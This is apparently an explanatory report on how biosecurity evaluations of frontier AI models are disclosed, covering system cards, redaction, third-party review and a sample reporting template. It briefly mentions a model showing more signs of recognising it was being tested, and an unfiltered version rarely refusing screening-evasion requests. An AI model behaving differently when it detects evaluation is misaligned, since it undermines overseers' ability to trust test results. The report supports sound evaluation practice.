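The card also explains the purpose of new tests and where their items came from. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test. Reporting that number is useful because a score on so few items is imprecise. If a model judged 15 of the 21 correctly (an invented score), the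 95% interval would run from about 52% to 91%. For another test, according to the card, Sequitur Research had the model carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Readers learn what kind of work the test covers without seeing any dangerous instructions.

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in the card that both models meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, which is a reason to be cautious about any low score.

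Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a fairly full account of its exercise with expert teams, judging by the passages Mowshowitz quotes. The account includes the time limit, the best feasibility score, the model's typical mistakes and problems with the software around it. The card also reports that 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished the task in time without the model, and it presents this only as their opinion.

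Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said what higher result would have triggered its next threshold. Stating such a result is also one of STREAM's criteria, and all three reports failed to meet it in 2025. *Section 2*, a summary on hugobowne's website of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall judgement may well be wiser than a rigid rule when the evidence is mixed, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Reed and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the developer publishes beforehand an example of the results that would signal much higher risk, without promising to be bound by it.

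### Ways to report under secrecy

The simplest protection is to publish total scores without results for each item, as SecureBio does. Outsiders then cannot compare two models item by item, but the evaluator can, and it can publish the difference in their scores with an uncertainty interval. It can also publish general facts about the item bank, such as when experts wrote the items and how many were rejected by other experts.

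A harmless sample item shows readers what kind of work the test requires. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 guide from the Canadian government, suggests inventing examples when the real ones are too sensitive. For instance, an invented item might describe a laboratory whose pond algae have turned pale since it installed a brighter lamp, and the model would have to name the likely cause and a way to check it. A good answer would suspect too much light and propose moving some of the algae farther from the lamp. The evaluator should say how typical the sample is, perhaps by giving the share of experts who got it right, because an easy sample would make a high score look unimpressive.

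STREAM also accepts a real item with the hazardous parts blacked out. The remaining text can show how long and detailed an answer has to be, but it may also reveal which kinds of task the evaluator considers dangerous. An invented item about as hard as the real ones is therefore safer.

Some details are too sensitive for any public report. Under STREAM, a developer can give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement should cover what the third party saw, how long it had and what it concluded. "We received the full results" is much weaker than "we read the full results and agree that the elicitation was thorough". The third party also has to be free to speak. The US centre CAISI might not have been, since the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June.

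Evaluators should mark anything they remove, for example with "one topic withheld, 14 items", so that readers can see the size of the gap and don't mistake the report for a complete one. SecureBio withholds material that falls within the requests BioTIER says models should refuse, or that outside experts advise it to withhold. The AEF-1 requirement to state whether omissions affect a report's conclusions is especially important when the missing results are the worst ones.

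An independent report, such as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), makes it harder for a developer to quote an evaluator selectively. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after receiving the final report and 18 days after receiving the preliminary findings. These dates let readers judge whether the review was rushed.

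SecureBio found that an early version of the model, tested without OpenAI's outside filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published this on 2 December, after the fix, when knowing about the weakness was much less useful to an attacker. The drawback was that SecureBio's own account came out 15 days after the model did.

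Reports also need corrections. OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to add, among other things, that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a grading change that did not apply to the published scores. Such errors are serious in a repeated test, because someone may later adjust the scores for a change that did not affect them. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its opinion. A correction should leave the old figure visible so that anyone who has used it can see what changed.

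### The planned NTI template

The working group that NTI convenes with Concordia AI plans a shared template with eight fields: the objective, the model or system tested, the procedure, the results, the assumptions, the uncertainty, the limitations and the decision the result should inform. The procedure field covers the tasks, the evaluator's access, the scoring and the baseline. The template has no separate field for redactions or who paid for the test, and both would be worth adding.

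A common template would help people notice when two evaluators tested different versions of a model or used different settings, but, as NTI points out, it cannot show that two tests measure the same ability. The group therefore also plans an exercise in which members use the same finding to decide on safeguards and release. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or had different thresholds.

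The group works only with information that is already lawfully public, because its members come from several countries and competing organisations. Members may not share exact prompts, weaknesses of particular models or unpublished test items. The template will therefore be most useful for public reports, and evaluators will still need a separate, secure way to give a government the details it leaves out.

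### A model entry

The entry below describes an invented round. It is short enough for a busy official to read but gives scientists most of what they need to question the result.

| Field | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether Model X can diagnose failed experiments as well as a practising biologist. The concern is that it could advise a malicious beginner. |
| Configuration | Version of 4 May, at the highest reasoning effort, with an offline copy of the scientific literature and no web access. We tested the launch version and a version without filters or trained refusals. |
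| Items | 300 open questions about harmless organisms, 200 of them shared with developers and 100 held out. Each version answered every item five times. An autograder marked all the answers, and blinded biologists checked a fifth of them. |
| Holdout gap | Without refusals, the model scored 51% on shared items and 48% on holdout items. The gap is 3 points (95% interval −9 to 15), which is no evidence of a leak but does not rule one out. |
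| Refusals | The launch version refused 90 items (30%). The other version refused none. |
| Score | Without refusals, 50% (95% interval 44% to 56%). The launch version scored 33% with refusals counted as wrong, or 47% on the items it answered. |
| Human baseline | 24 biologists with doctorates answered 25 items each and averaged 39% (95% interval 33% to 45%). They had 30 minutes per item and could use the internet but not AI. |
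| Decision rule | We gave this rule to a government institute on 2 April. If the whole interval for the version without refusals is above 40%, the concern is confirmed. If it is all below 20%, the concern is dismissed. Otherwise, we test further. |
| Conclusion | The concern is confirmed, and the developer should keep its strongest biology safeguards. The result does not show that a beginner could carry out the advice in a laboratory. |
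| Withheld | All items except one sample, and the name of one topic. The institute read the full report and agrees that these omissions do not change the conclusion. |

The decision rule is useful only if readers can believe that the evaluator wrote it before seeing the results. If the rule is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can post a digital fingerprint of the file containing it before the round. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A trusted party can later check that the file it receives produces the same code.

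### The same result, badly reported

A developer could describe the same round like this:

> Outside experts tested Model X on 300 difficult biology questions. It scored 33%, below the average of 39% for biologists with doctorates. We found no sign of a significant increase in risk.

Both figures are correct, but the conclusion is the opposite of the full entry's. The 33% comes from the launch version and counts 90 refusals as wrong answers. Someone who got past the safeguards would have a model that scores 50%, well above the biologists' average.

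The poor version also leaves out the decision rule, so readers can't tell that the developer chose the standard of "no sign of a significant increase" afterwards. Even if the rule had applied to the launch version's score of 33%, it would have called for further testing, because the interval for that score runs from about 28% to 38%.

The omissions would be more misleading in the next round. If the next model were no better at biology but refused nothing, its reported score would rise from 33% to about 50%, and readers could not tell that only the refusals had changed.

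### How much to publish

The main argument for fuller disclosure is that developers have a commercial interest in the result and outsiders need a way to check it. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest evaluators also make mistakes, which other people can find only if the report has enough detail. A second source rarely confirms a result. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests in their database. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in over half the cases.

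Those who want less disclosure can reply that mistakes in a report can usually be fixed, but nobody can take back a hazardous detail once it is public. A detail that seems harmless alone may help an attacker who combines it with others or asks a later model to fill in the gaps. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that it is safe. Elicitation is the hardest case because a full account of how to get a model to perform its best on biology tasks could help an attacker do the same. The Forum would let the public know how many hours the evaluator spent on elicitation and, in general terms, what tools it used, but would keep the details within trusted networks.

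ISED instead makes openness the default, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes ISED's guide as a case for maximum transparency. But even ISED would withhold hazardous datasets, methods of getting past safeguards, and a large proportion of the test items. It worries that developers could use published items to generate similar ones for training.

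The two sides therefore agree on more than their starting points suggest. The test items and any unfixed weakness should stay private, but there is little security reason to hide the number of items, the refusal rate, the margin of error or the human baseline. A developer that omits these figures should have to explain why.

Open-weight models are an exception to the usual practice of fixing a weakness before publishing it, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. The Forum would generally allow evaluators to name a model that is already public, since outside security experts can then help reduce the risk, but naming it could also attract attackers. It is probably best to tell governments and the companies hosting the model first, give them a fixed time to prepare, and then publish the finding without the method.
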